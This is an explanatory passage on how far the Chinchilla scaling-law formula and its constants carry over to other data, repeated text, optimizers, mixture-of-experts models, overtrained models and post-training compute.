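The form of the Chinchilla formula carries over to other kinds of data much better than its constants do. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the formula to models of particle collisions, using runs of at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and predicted the losses of five models that the team trained afterwards. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. The fitted α was 0.225, compared with 0.348 in Epoch AI's refit for text, so halving the parameter term takes about 22 times as many parameters for the collision models and about 7 times as many for text.

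Within language the differences are smaller but still matter. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites a finding by DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, that better text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Delphi's vocabulary is also four times the size of Chinchilla's, so DeepMind's E of 1.69 and Epoch's 1.82 don't apply to the losses Marin measures.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws and found that model families scale differently. They are often similar enough, though, that a new family's behaviour can be predicted from one trained model and constants from other families. A team that can train only one or two models might therefore keep published exponents and refit the overall level of the loss curve to its own results. Using DeepMind's constants without any new runs is much riskier.

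Repeated text is another case the constants don't cover. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models and found that up to four passes over the same text cost almost nothing compared with fresh text, while by about 40 passes further repetition was worthless. They keep the Chinchilla formula but replace D with an effective number of tokens,

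D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass and R* a fitted constant. However long training lasts, D′ never exceeds U(1 + R*). The advice on model size changes too. With 25 billion distinct tokens and about 10^22 FLOP, the Chinchilla rule gave a model of 8.67 billion parameters, which reached a loss of 2.376. A model of 6.34 billion parameters that made more passes over the text reached 2.359.

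### Optimizers, schedules and sparse models

Changing the optimizer or learning-rate schedule changes the losses, and therefore the fitted constants. Published tuning rules don't agree well enough to correct for this. For a model of one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, three laws that Ajroldi and colleagues list give best learning rates of about 0.0021, 0.0016 and 0.0006. They also found that lowering the learning rate at the end of training helps by an amount that varies with model size, data, batch size and peak learning rate. Someone who fitted constants to runs without this phase therefore couldn't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

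Mixture-of-experts models change the allocation as well. Marin's mixture-of-experts model has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any token. At 10^23 FLOP, it can train on about one trillion tokens, or 65 per active parameter and 8 per stored parameter. Marin's dense model used 24 tokens per parameter at the same budget. Neither ratio matches the dense one, so a developer can't convert the dense constants by substituting the active parameter count.

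### Models trained past the optimum

Marin's card warns that its recipe, like the 2022 rule, ignores the compute needed to run the model after training. The formula can estimate how much more training compute a smaller model would need to reach the same loss. By Epoch AI's constants, a 38-billion-parameter model could have matched the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a tenth of the training compute, but it would need nearly five times as much compute to process each token.

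The estimate is only a rough guide, because Qwen3's 4,500 tokens per parameter is 13 times the highest ratio in DeepMind's experiments. At that ratio, the parameter term makes up almost 90% of the predicted reducible loss. The prediction also relies on the additive assumption in the range where Videau and colleagues and Ajroldi and colleagues found it weakest.

### Compute spent after pretraining

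The C in the formula counts only pretraining compute. Developers then train models further on specialised text, on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, and the formula has no term for this later training. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a floor and a power law in model size to finished chat and reasoning models. The fitted floor fell to zero in three of the four families, so the data could not determine it.

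Even continued training on ordinary text needs its own constants. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tracks Delphi models as they train further on mathematics and fits E, A and one exponent separately for each combination of data mixture and learning rate. The compute variable is still the compute used to train the original model, so the law can forecast how a larger starting model would do after the same extra training, but not the effect of more extra training. The paper checks these forecasts on models of 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP.
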